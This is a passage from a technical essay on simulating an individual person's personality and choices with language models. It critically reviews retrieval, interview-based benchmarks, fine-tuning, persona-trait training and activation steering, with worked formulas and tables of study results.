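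These dilemmas are a hard test, because each one forces a choice between values that most people share. Ruth's view of a job offer may be easier to predict from an interview that covers her attitude to money. The sample is also small. Still, reproducing someone's traits is poor evidence that a simulation will make that person's choices.

### Searching a person's past words

Ten years of messages contain many real choices, but the messages may not fit in a prompt, and most are irrelevant to any given question. Retrieval takes four steps to select the relevant passages and add only those to the prompt.

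1. A program splits the record into passages. In a message archive, a natural passage is something a friend wrote to Ruth together with her reply.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When a new message arrives, the program embeds it too and compares it with every stored vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

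$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

4. The program copies the $k$ most similar passages into the prompt, and the model answers as Ruth with those passages in view.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what each one means. Suppose instead that there are only three, which stand for work, money and daily arrangements, and that the friend's message about the job in another city has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0).

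| Passage in Ruth's archive | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| She tells a colleague not to resign before the new contract is in writing | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 |
| She describes how she lost money on a flat | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.80 |
| She will be ten minutes late for a meeting | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0.48 |

All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products. For the first passage, this is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.94. With $k = 2$, the passages about the contract and the flat go into the prompt. From these a model could well produce Ruth's actual advice, which was to check the notice period and find out what flats cost before signing anything. The passages also give the model examples of how she writes.

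Searching for messages with a similar meaning can miss relevant ones. If the friend asks to borrow the deposit, a search will return old messages about loans and flats. But Ruth is saving for medical treatment, and her answer may depend on that. A message about her illness won't resemble a question about a deposit, so the search is likely to miss it.

### Comparing the methods on public figures

InterviewSim is the largest comparison of these methods. Li and colleagues used 23,536 interview transcripts from 1,000 public figures, or about 11.5 hours of talk per person. They treated the oldest 80% of each person's interviews as the record and kept the most recent 20% for testing. Their main experiment covered 100 people with especially long records and 30,355 test questions. GPT-4.1 answered each question in the person's voice, with one of eight inputs: the name alone, a short or a long extract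 from Wikipedia, the person's earlier question-and-answer pairs in date order (100, 500 or 1,000 pairs), 100 retrieved pairs, or 50 retrieved pairs plus 50 recent ones. To retrieve pairs, the researchers compared the new question only with the stored questions, not the stored answers.

They scored the replies in four ways. Content similarity, from 1 to 5, compares a reply with the person's real answer. The contradiction ratio is the share of replies that conflict with a summary of facts from the person's test interviews. A multiple-choice test checks single facts. For personality similarity, a judge model reads all the replies and rates each Big Five trait as low (1), neutral (2) or high (3), then does the same for the person's real answers. With $t_i$ for the real person's level on trait $i$ and $g_i$ for the simulation's,

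$$\text{personality similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{5} |t_i - g_i|.$$

If a simulation of Ruth seemed high in extraversion where she seems low, and matched her on everything else, it would score 1 − 2/10, or 80%. Three models judged everything except the multiple-choice test. The table lists the scores they gave in the order GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Input | Personality (%) | Contradictions (%) | Content (1–5) | Multiple choice (%) |
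|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 71.0 / 71.8 / 79.4 | 7.1 / 19.9 / 16.3 | 3.27 / 2.21 / 2.60 | 85.9 |
| Short Wikipedia profile | 68.0 / 74.0 / 79.6 | 6.3 / 20.1 / 16.2 | 3.31 / 2.17 / 2.62 | 86.0 |
| 100 pairs by date | 74.8 / 72.8 / 82.4 | 6.1 / 16.2 / 13.8 | 3.24 / 2.50 / 2.80 | 87.3 |
| 1,000 pairs by date | 75.6 / 70.2 / 69.8 | 5.7 / 12.4 / 10.4 | 3.34 / 2.62 / 2.86 | 89.3 |
| 100 retrieved pairs | 78.4 / 75.6 / 84.0 | 6.3 / 14.9 / 12.6 | 3.52 / 2.61 / 2.94 | 87.7 |
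| 50 retrieved, 50 recent | 77.4 / 74.2 / 84.0 | 5.8 / 14.3 / 12.5 | 3.54 / 2.58 / 2.97 | 87.5 |

Interviews helped more than biographies. A Wikipedia extract about seven times as long as the short profile did not significantly improve personality similarity or multiple-choice test scores. Li and colleagues also found that retrieval tends to preserve personality, while a long record in date order reduces contradictions. The evidence on contradictions is stronger, since all three judges found significantly fewer with 1,000 pairs in date order than with 100 retrieved pairs. Retrieval led on personality by 14.2 points according to Gemini and 5.4 according to Claude, but its 2.8-point lead according to GPT-4o could be due to chance.

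The comparison also mixes the effects of order and length, because the record in date order was ten times as long. When both inputs had 100 pairs, retrieval scored higher on personality with all three judges, and had fewer contradictions according to two of them. So length, rather than the order of the pairs, seems to prevent contradictions. It is unclear why a longer record would make the personality less accurate. The drop in accuracy comes between 100 and 500 pairs, and GPT-4o's scores don't show it.

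In a control experiment, simulations given ten relevant pairs did slightly better than those given 100 pairs picked at random. With the random pairs, GPT-4o gave the simulations 3.38 for content and 76.0% for personality, and found contradictions in 6.90% of replies. With the relevant pairs, the figures were 3.46, 77.0% and 6.47%.

Personality similarity should be judged against a practical ceiling below 100%, since even the same person doesn't come across identically every time. When Li and colleagues compared people's earlier interviews with their later ones, the average similarity was 89.4%. Contradiction ratios have a different weakness. Questions about plain facts such as age or education produced contradictions in roughly 16–23% of replies, and questions about motives and values in fewer than 3.5%. The lower ratio doesn't mean the models understood people's values better than their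 biographies, because a vague reply about what matters in life contradicts nothing and the judge was told to choose "neutral" when in doubt.

For the full set of 1,000 people, Li and colleagues tested only three inputs: the name, the short profile and 100 pairs by date. The contradiction rate was 27% to 40% higher than for the first 100 people. The researchers attributed this to shorter interview records, but the rate also rose for the name-only prompt, which contains no interviews. GPT-4.1's pretraining data probably included less about these people. It would include nothing about a private person like Ruth, so her name alone would be useless and her record would have to supply everything. Among the first 100 people, retrieval helped about as much for those with the shortest records as for those with the longest, which is some reassurance.

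### Do richer profiles help?

InterviewSim tests the effect of giving a model more of a real person's words. Two other studies tested adding detail to persona descriptions and reached opposite conclusions. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that richer profiles improve simulated personalities. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* reports that more detail makes personas harder to tell apart and often less accurate, an effect its researchers call "persona manifold collapse".

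| | Bai and colleagues | *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Five invented individuals, then populations of 600 | Combinations of attributes, and profiles of ideal customers |
| Meaning of "more detail" | A full life description in place of little more than age, gender and occupation | One more attribute at each step, or a customer profile in place of age and gender |
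| Models | DeepSeek-V3 | Several Qwen, Llama and GPT models |
| Main measures | Whether repeated questionnaire answers formed a separate cluster for each persona | Distance between personas in the model's internal activations; accuracy at predicting audience response |
| Result | Richer personas were easier to tell apart | Richer personas lay closer together, and customer profiles predicted worse |

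Bai and colleagues had each persona take the 120-item personality questionnaire 300 times. They then mixed unlabeled results from different personas and used a clustering program to sort them by persona. A score of 1 means perfect sorting and 0 means chance. For all five personas together, the score rose from 0.73 with the short versions to 0.98 with the full ones. Nearly all of the gain came from one pair of similar personas, whose score rose from 0.08 to 0.92. The program already separated the other pairs almost perfectly with the short versions.

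The opposing study instead measured how far apart personas were in a model's internal activations. Models answered a fixed set of questions in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for each persona into one point in a space of many dimensions. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mean distance between personas was 14.38 when they consisted only of age and gender, 7.55 with education added, and 5.90 with decision style and background as well. The distances shrank more in models fine-tuned as assistants than in their base versions. Longer text was not the cause, since the distances showed no downward trend when the researchers stretched the same attributes from 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 2,000.

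These two results are compatible, because adding attributes may well bring personas closer together and still make them easier to distinguish. How easily one can tell two personas apart depends on the distance between them and on how much each varies from one run to the next. Two personas that are 14 units apart but vary by 10 overlap more than two that are 6 apart and vary by 1. In Bai's similar pair, the distance between the centres grew only from 2.0 to 2.6, and most of the improvement came from each persona's answers becoming more consistent. The activation study has only one averaged point per persona, so it can't detect such a change.

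The evidence on accuracy conflicts more directly, but the studies on both sides changed other things along with the amount of detail. In the activation study, groups of simulated people described only by age and gender judged whether marketing emails would get high or low engagement. They were right 70% of the time, compared with 59% for groups built from ideal-customer profiles. For brands' social media posts, the figures were about 62% and 51–53%. But an ideal customer is the person a company hopes to reach, and real audiences include many other people. The groups described only by age and gender included people of all ages, so they may have done better because they covered the audience, not because their descriptions were short.

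Bai and colleagues compared how the Big Five traits vary with age in simulated and real populations. The distance between the simulated and real age curves was 70 for ordinary generated profiles. It fell to 63 when a prompt asked for honest, less idealized answers, to 51 when the model wrote the profiles like a novelist, and to 24 with characters from published fiction. They interpreted this as a law that detail and realism improve simulation. But the first improvement involved no extra detail, and the last used a different source of personas. A simpler explanation is that the ordinary profiles were far too agreeable and conscientious, and fictional characters corrected this because novelists tend to write about people with faults.

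The more serious gap for simulating Ruth is that neither team compared a persona with a real individual. A detailed profile that got her completely wrong could pass Bai's tests if the persona was consistent and easy to tell from Marek's. The activation study found large differences between kinds of detail. Combinations such as education with gender kept personas distinct and close to human answers on some tasks, while political identity with income often did the reverse. This suggests deciding which facts a persona needs before deciding how many to include.

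### Which facts are missing

Suppose a friend asks Ruth to open a café with her. Someone who knows Ruth's personality scores, school history and taste in music still can't predict her answer without knowing whether she trusts this friend with money and whether she wants to leave her job. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Is He Extroverted?*, call such facts missing relevant personas. They took 300 questions from the scripts of *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*, each requiring a character to make a choice. Annotators saw the conversation leading up to each question and the character's age, gender and relationship to the questioner, then listed the unknown facts most likely to decide the answer.

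They found 3.5 such facts per question on average. Only 29% of these were personality traits, while 25% concerned relationships, 19% tastes and 14% beliefs. The rest were goals, past experiences and attributes such as income. So even perfect Big Five scores would leave most of the deciding facts unknown.

Language models were only fair at spotting what was missing. The best, Qwen3-32B, found 58% of the facts on the annotators' lists, and about 40% of its suggestions were on those lists. The models named relationships too rarely (3–14% of their suggestions) and goals too often. Some of the mismatch reflects the task itself, since the annotators' lists overlapped by only 59%. The facts GPT-4.1 suggested scored higher for average influence on the decision than those on the human lists, but GPT-4.1 also did the scoring.

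Su and colleagues did not test whether supplying the missing facts improved the simulations. The claim that the right facts matter more than the number of facts therefore rests partly on other work. In InterviewSim, ten relevant passages did better than a hundred random ones, and the one-hour interviews yielded plenty of material but rarely the information needed to settle a dilemma.

They propose that a model work out what it doesn't know about the person in a given situation and then ask. Ruth would have to answer three or four questions about the café, which would give up much less of her privacy than handing over ten years of messages. This approach is no use for simulating the dead, and little use to a company that wants thousands of predictions without troubling anyone. The questions would also be personal, because beliefs, goals and relationships strongly influenced the characters'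 decisions and were among the facts that GPT-4.1 rated hardest for an outsider to learn.

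## Simulating a person by changing the model's weights or activations

Persona prompting uses an assistant-trained chatbot without modifying it. If that training has narrowed the ways the model can write, no description of Ruth will fully reproduce her voice. A developer can avoid this limit by starting from a model that never had assistant training, training the chatbot further on Ruth's messages, or changing its activations while it writes.

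### How assistant training narrows a model

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chatbots can play the people who use them. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant had replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A person who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, offered one 61% of the time. Although the prompt had told GPT-4o to be brief and make occasional typos, an AI-text detector rated its opening messages 3% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages.

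The researchers then trained small Llama models on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's side instead of the assistant's, given a short summary of what the user wanted. The larger one, UserLM-8b, offered an answer only 6% of the time, and the detector rated its messages 80% likely to be human. The model beat GPT-4o on all six of the team's measures.

They also conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but their results better support a weaker claim, that a stronger assistant isn't reliably a better simulator. GPT-4o did stay in the user's role less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (39% against 80%). But the larger model of each pair, GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant, did better on three of the six measures, sometimes narrowly.

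Their evidence on where to start training is more useful to someone simulating Ruth. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a text surprises a model. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 7 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. User models trained from a base model (pretraining only) predicted real users' messages better than those trained from an assistant. Of those trained from an assistant, the larger did worse, with a perplexity of 27.25 against 18.45 for the smaller, so assistant training seems to leave tendencies that further training does not easily remove.

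Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, offer an explanation. Pretraining text comes from a vast number of writers, so a base model has to guess what sort of person is writing in order to predict the next word. Let $c$ be the conversation so far, $u$ the next message, and $z$ the writer's unstated character, mood and goals. Then

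$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

Here $p(z \mid c)$ is the probability of each kind of writer given the conversation, and $p(u \mid c, z)$ is the probability that such a writer would send this message. Suppose writers like Ruth and writers like Marek are equally common, but those like Marek are nine times as likely to send a message such as "go!!". After that message, the model should give a 90% probability to a writer like Marek and continue in a style that fits. A sample of someone's messages can therefore pick out a persona without any description. Assistant training mostly removes this effect, because it teaches the model to write in one voice whatever the conversation, and rewards pooled from many people also push it toward a single voice.

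The team compared seven base models with their assistant versions on five collections of conversations. In one, a traveller with a private list of preferences plans a trip with a helper, who opens by asking how they are. The real traveller and a base model both replied that they were fine. The assistant version did too, but also asked for COVID-friendly recommendations with outdoor seating. Assistant versions stated between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

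The larger base models also scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are, with 1 meaning they are statistically indistinguishable. Their assistant versions scored substantially lower. However, MAUVE compares whole collections, so swapping the model's replies for Ruth with its replies for Marek would not change the score.

Perplexity does test how well a model matches the particular person speaking, but the two teams' results seem to conflict. Kang and colleagues report that base models predict people's next messages more accurately than assistants do. Naous and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter base model without further training did worse than its assistant version, with a perplexity of 40.86 against 36.29 on one dataset. This may be because Kang's models always received at least one message from each speaker, whereas Naous's also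 had to predict opening messages from a summary of the user's goal, without any of the user's own writing to distinguish them from other people.

Base models also drift off topic and lose track of a speaker's goals in long conversations. Kang's team therefore pairs each one with an assistant and calls the pair a tandem model. The base model writes several candidate replies, and the assistant picks one but can't edit it. In hotel and restaurant bookings, the tandem came closest to the order in which people ask, inform and confirm, and it stayed nearly as varied as the base model alone. A developer could simulate Ruth by showing the assistant her record and having it pick the reply most like her, but Kang's team only had it pick the reply that best fit the conversation.

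### Training on one person's messages

Fine-tuning on Ruth's own text uses her messages as training examples. Each example pairs a situation $x$, such as her friend's message about the job, with her real reply $y$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is large when the model gives a low probability to the words she actually wrote. If it gives her next word a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it adds only 0.7.

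Adjusting every weight for every person would be expensive, and each person would need a full copy of the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small addition to them. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that trains a separate LoRA add-on for each user to turn AI-edited text back into that user's style. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted version is

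$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. Each row of $A$ detects one pattern in the incoming numbers, and the matching column of $B$ determines how the output changes when that pattern occurs. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With $r = 16$, the two small matrices contain 131,072 numbers between them, or less than 1% as many.

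The loss counts only the user's own words, although the model's input also includes the text before them. If the loss included the incoming messages in a message archive, the add-on would learn to write like Ruth's friends as well as like Ruth.

Changing a model's style may take surprisingly few examples. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports LoRA experiments with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Before training, 22% of its answers had a conversational tone. Training in small steps on 100 examples raised this only to 23%, and 1,000 examples raised it to 91%. With steps ten times as large, 100 examples raised it to 92%. The model could already produce a conversational tone, though, and Ruth's particular mixture of full sentences and dry questions may take more examples.

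Ten years of her messages would contain far more than 1,000 examples, but a model would learn from them how she writes better than how she makes choices. Every word counts equally in the training loss, so thousands of messages about running late outweigh the few in which she decides something important. A developer could give those few more weight or rely on retrieval for them, but would have to test both methods on the same person's record to find out which works better.

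### Training traits with BIG5-CHAT

Few researchers have one person's archive, so most train on text from many people and group it by personality. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) describes LoRA training on posts with Myers-Briggs labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the Big Five instead in *BIG5-CHAT*. They point out that persona prompts often take their descriptions from the questionnaires later used to test the model. A model told it is "the life of the party" can agree with that questionnaire item without sounding any more outgoing.

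They started with 846,304 Facebook posts and their authors' Big Five scores, reduced each score to "high" or "low", and trained one generator per trait. Posts aren't conversations, so they took 10,000 everyday scenes from SODA, a set of dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and produced new replies by combining a trait generator with a dialogue model. At each step, both models give every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the program adds the two:

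$$z^{\text{combined}} = z^{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z^{\text{expert}}.$$

Here "expert" means the trait generator and $\gamma$ sets its influence. Turning logits into probabilities involves exponentials, so adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$p^{\text{combined}}(w) \propto p^{\text{base}}(w)\, \big(p^{\text{expert}}(w)\big)^{\gamma}.$$

This is why the method is known as a product of experts. Suppose only two words are possible, "stick" (to the plan) and "try" (something new). The dialogue model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the generator for high openness gives them 20% and 80%. With $\gamma = 1$, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the combined probabilities are 27% and 73%. A word is likely only if both models give it a reasonable probability, which keeps the reply relevant while moving it towards the trait. The paper describes the added term as a scaled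 difference between the two sets of logits, but the printed formula contains no subtraction. With a subtraction, the result would still be a product of the two models' probabilities, but with different exponents.

Each of the 10,000 scenes received two replies for each of five traits, one high and one low in that trait, making 100,000 dialogues of one message and one reply. To check the generators, the researchers trained a classifier to predict trait levels from Facebook posts. It identified the intended level in 80% of the generators' posts and 59% of the posts GPT-4o-mini wrote when instructed to show a given level. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was trained on the same posts as the generators, which probably raised the generators' score.

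They then used LoRA to train two Llama 3 models on the dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the reply with the wanted trait level. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two replies to the same message, here one high and one low in the trait, and makes the wanted reply more probable relative to the other. The table gives average scores on two personality questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. Each cell shows the score, on a scale from 1 to 5, when the model was meant to be high on a trait, then the score when it was meant to be low.

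| Method | BFI, 8B model | BFI, 70B model | IPIP-NEO, 8B model | IPIP-NEO, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions | 4.7 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 1.6 | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.9 / 1.4 |
| SFT | 4.8 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| DPO | 4.6 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 4.7 / 2.3 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training works better than prompting, but the margin is at most 0.4 points, and on some of these scores prompting does as well or better. More extreme answers also score better, but few people answer 5.0 on every question about a trait, so a method that gets closer to 5.0 isn't necessarily more lifelike.

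The side effects of prompting are a better argument for training. With no assigned personality, the 70B model scored 59.8 on mathematics. A prompt to be low in conscientiousness cut this to 32.1, and a prompt to be high in neuroticism cut it to 29.1. Careless or anxious people aren't usually that much worse at mathematics, so the prompts seem to have produced caricatures. After SFT for the same two personalities, the model scored 62.5 and 59.4. SFT also reproduced the correlations between traits in human data more accurately than prompting did. Not all training avoids the side effects, since DPO for high neuroticism cut the mathematics score to 22.1.

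BIG5-CHAT simulates a high or low level of one trait at a time, not an individual. Even combining the two levels across all five traits would allow only 32 personalities. No setting matches someone with an agreeableness of 3.4. Ruth could use the "low extraversion" setting, but so could millions of other people.

### Shifting a model's activations

Activation steering leaves the weights alone. While a language model runs, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. If the activations for generous replies differ consistently from those for selfish replies, adding the difference should make the next reply more generous. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses the simplest recipe for such a steering vector. With $P_i$ and $N_i$ for the average activations in the $i$-th pair of altruistic and non-altruistic replies, and $S$ for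 the set of pairs, the vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} (P_i - N_i).$$

Zhu and colleagues' Personality Activation Search, mentioned earlier, fits the shift in activations to one person's questionnaire answers. It works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier words. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 1,024 attention heads.

The data come from PAPI. For each person, the program takes statements from the 120-item questionnaire and asks whether "you" agree, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It records the output of every head for both versions. On 60% of these examples it trains a probe for each head, a small classifier that tries to tell positive examples from negative ones:

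$$p_\theta(x) = \text{sigmoid}(\langle \theta, x \rangle).$$

Here $x$ is the head's output and $\theta$ is a list of learned weights. The published description labels the "Yes" versions positive and the "No" versions negative, but doesn't explain how the person's own answers are used. Taken literally, this would teach the probe to detect agreement in general, so Ruth and Marek would get the same direction. Presumably the version that matches the person's answer counts as positive, so if Ruth denies making friends easily, the "No" version would be positive for her.

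The program then tests the probes on the remaining 40% of examples and keeps the heads whose probes do best. Keeping 24 heads worked slightly better than 6 or 12, and clearly better than 48. In each chosen head, the program adds a shift along the probe's direction:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\Big(\text{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\, \sigma_l^h\Big).$$

In this formula, $x_l$ is the activation that enters layer $l$. The matrix $P_l^h$ maps it into the space of head $h$, $\text{Att}_l^h$ is the head's calculation, and $Q_l^h$ maps the result back. The method adds only the term $\alpha\,\sigma_l^h$, where $\sigma_l^h$ points along the probe's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. Suppose a head's output gives a probe score of 0.6, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 65%. If both $\theta$ and $\sigma_l^h$ have length 1, a shift with $\alpha = 2$ raises the score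 to 2.6 and the probability to 93%.

Too small a shift has no effect, and too large a one exaggerates the trait, so the last step is to search for the $\alpha$ between 0 and 10 that brings the model's answers closest to the person's. The search repeatedly narrows the interval, which assumes that the error has a single lowest point. The whole adjustment requires storing about 1,000 numbers per person, by the team's count. Fitting it took about a quarter as long as DPO and a fifth as long as PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

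### Results on the questionnaires

Zhu's team calls its measure of distance from the person's answers the Aligned Score. For trait $d$,

$$\text{Aligned Score}_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_{d,i}}\sum_{\kappa}\big|f(\text{LLM}(\kappa)) - f(\text{Person}_i(\kappa))\big|,$$

where $M$ is the number of people, $N_{d,i}$ is the number of test questions on that trait for person $i$, $\kappa$ is a question, and $f$ turns an answer into a number from 1 to 5. The worst possible score is 4. If Ruth answers 2 and the model answers 4, that question contributes 2.

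The published version also includes the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The table adds up the scores for the five ordinary traits and the three dark ones, and a lower total is better.

| Method | Model | Big Five | Dark Triad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality Activation Search | Llama 3 8B | 4.41 | 4.48 | 8.89 |
| Person's answers in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | 5.96 | 5.19 | 11.15 |
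| Written description in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | 7.03 | 5.22 | 12.25 |
| DPO | Llama 3 8B | 7.45 | 5.52 | 12.97 |
| PPO | Llama 3 8B | 7.62 | 5.65 | 13.27 |
| Personality Activation Search | Llama 3 70B | 4.74 | 4.47 | 9.21 |
| Person's answers in the prompt | Llama 3 70B | 5.21 | 4.73 | 9.94 |
| Person's answers in the prompt | GPT-4o | 4.42 | 2.39 | 6.81 |

Steering beat every alternative tested on the same model in this study. The researchers also claim in their introduction that their method outperforms GPT-4o, but their results contradict this. GPT-4o with the person's answers in its prompt matched steering on the Big Five and was far ahead on the Dark Triad, although the researchers left out the roughly 20% of questions that GPT-4o refused to answer. Steering's lead over prompting also shrank from 2.26 points on the small Llama model to 0.73 on the large one. Prompting improves with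 a better model, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

GPT-4o's total error was 6.81 when the prompt contained a person's raw answers and 12.92 when it contained a prose description based on those answers. The description evidently lost much of what the answers contained.

DPO and PPO did so badly that they are weak baselines. On the Big Five, DPO was wrong by an average of 1.49 points per question and PPO by 1.52. If a person's answers were spread evenly across the five options, always choosing the middle option would be wrong by an average of 1.2 points. DPO may have done badly because its training set-up paired each answer with its opposite, such as "very accurate" with "very inaccurate", and dropped neutral answers, which have no opposite. The model therefore never learned to give a neutral answer.

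PPO's failure is more surprising, because its reward depended on the target person. The reward was minus the distance between the model's answer and the person's, so the same answer could earn 0 for Ruth and −3 for Marek. The researchers trained each model for only 250 steps, which may not have been enough. This kind of reward is also hard to compute without the person's own answer, which is available for a questionnaire but not for a new message from a friend.

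Ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer comparison for steering. In an appendix, full fine-tuning scored 4.89 on the Big Five and LoRA scored 4.94, compared with 4.41 for steering. Steering differs from both by about 0.1 points per question.

### Did the test repeat the training questions?

The model learns from a person's answers to the 120-item questionnaire and is tested on predicting their answers to a 300-item one. Zhu and colleagues say in the first version of their paper that the longer questionnaire includes every item in the shorter one. Unless they removed the shared items, 120 of the 300 test questions (40%) also appeared in training. In the published version, they say they left out the 120 items in a later test of free writing, but they don't mention doing so for the main results.

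Each person's answer to a repeated item may even be a single response used twice. The team writes that each participant completed both questionnaires, but WestlakeNLP's *PAPI* release contains one dataset of about 307,000 records and another of about 619,000. These are the sizes of two existing public samples, one for the long form and one for the short. The researchers therefore probably took each person's "120 answers" from that person's long form. If so, the model could get a repeated question exactly right by copying.

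How much this matters depends on the method. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the average error on repeated questions and $e_{\text{new}}$ the error on the rest, so that the overall error is

$$e = 0.4\, e_{\text{old}} + 0.6\, e_{\text{new}}.$$

GPT-4o had the person's answers in its prompt and an overall Big Five error of 0.88 per question. If it copied every repeated answer, its error on new questions was 0.88 / 0.6 ≈ 1.47, which is worse than always choosing the middle option. The small Llama model can't have copied much, because its error with the same kind of prompt was 1.19, and perfect copying would imply an error of 1.99 on new questions, worse than random answers. Steering stores too few numbers to memorise 120 answers well, but its probes and steering strength were still fitted to those answers. The overlap therefore makes all the Big Five results look better than they should, and probably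 improves GPT-4o's results more than steering's.

The Dark Triad test avoids the problem, because the model learns from 18 questions and has to predict the other 9. Steering the small Llama still beat prompting it, with an error of 1.49 points per question compared with 1.73, but neither was accurate. Prompting GPT-4o gave an error of 0.80.

The choice of people may also have lowered steering's error. The researchers sorted the respondents into 300 clusters and tested the person nearest the centre of each, which could favour people with typical answers. In a separate analysis by age, steering's error ranged from 1.00 to 1.53 across traits and age groups, compared with 0.72 to 0.98 in the main results. An overall average can't be lower than every group's average, so the two analyses must have differed in their people or settings. The higher figures may be more realistic for an ordinary person.

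### From questionnaire answers to conversation

Even a perfect Aligned Score would only show that the model answers the questionnaire as Ruth would. To go further, Zhu and colleagues asked steered models to write about each remaining statement. Given "Would never cheat on my taxes", a model had to describe a scene with actions, thoughts and feelings. Three human evaluators then judged how well the text fitted the target person's answer to that statement. They preferred the steered model's text in 41% of cases and text from a model prompted with the person's answers in 21%, and called the rest a tie. The results were nearly the same when the evaluators judged models fitted to their own personalities. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap was smaller, at 31% to 27%.

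So steering affects more than answers to multiple-choice questions. But a four-part essay on tax honesty isn't a conversation, and the evaluators had no text by the target person to compare it with. In one of the team's examples, they steered a model for a user with high conscientiousness and low extraversion who was nervous about a job interview. At the strength they call optimal, the model produced nine numbered steps, including coding practice and a thank-you email, and at a higher strength it produced twelve. That may be good advice for such a person, but the model is still an assistant giving advice, only more thoroughly. Ruth would score much the same on both traits, but she would respond by asking how long the notice period is.

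Personality questionnaires may also be unusually easy for a language model. Kang and colleagues point out that people's word choice reflects their personality and that people often describe themselves in writing, so pretraining text contains many examples of self-descriptions alongside the writer's word choice. They note that simulated people answer these questionnaires plausibly, but that their traits correlate more strongly with one another than real people's do.

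### Which traits resist steering

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) summarises two recent findings about the Big Five. Frising and Balcells found that linear directions in a model's activations are good for detecting traits but weaker for changing them. This could be a problem for Personality Activation Search, which chooses its heads by how well they detect traits. Bhandari and colleagues found that the directions for different traits aren't independent. If the directions for conscientiousness and agreeableness had a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving a model two units towards conscientiousness would also move it one unit towards agreeableness. Adding five separate shifts therefore isn't enough to match Ruth on five traits at once.

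Some traits also conflict with assistant training. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering raised a model's score by 81.0 points for carelessness and 39.6 for being outgoing, but only 4.9 for self-interest. A steered simulation of a selfish person may therefore be too kind. Still, when Li and colleagues asked their 70B model for low agreeableness, it scored close to 1, whether they used prompting or training. It may be easier to make a model describe itself as disagreeable than to make it behave that way.

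*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering works well for specific style cues but poorly for whole identities. The same fixed shift also applies whether Ruth is writing to her boss or her sister, unless the program varies it with the situation. Steering may be most promising for reproducing her manner. A developer could subtract the activations for a default assistant's replies from those for her real replies to the same messages, then add the difference to the model's activations as it writes. This direction would come from her own words instead of the boxes she ticked on a form, but computing it would require enough of her private messages to average out their topics.

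## Why ordinary reward signals miss personality

Fine-tuning on Ruth's messages uses only replies she wrote. Reinforcement learning can also use replies the model generates, as long as a reward signal scores them. Ruth hasn't answered a new message from a friend, so a developer can't compare the model's replies with hers and will usually score them with a general reward model instead.

### From raters' choices to a reward

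A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of a next word. To train one, a developer shows raters two replies to the same message and records which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links these choices to rewards. With $r(x, y)$ for the reward of reply $y$ to message $x$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

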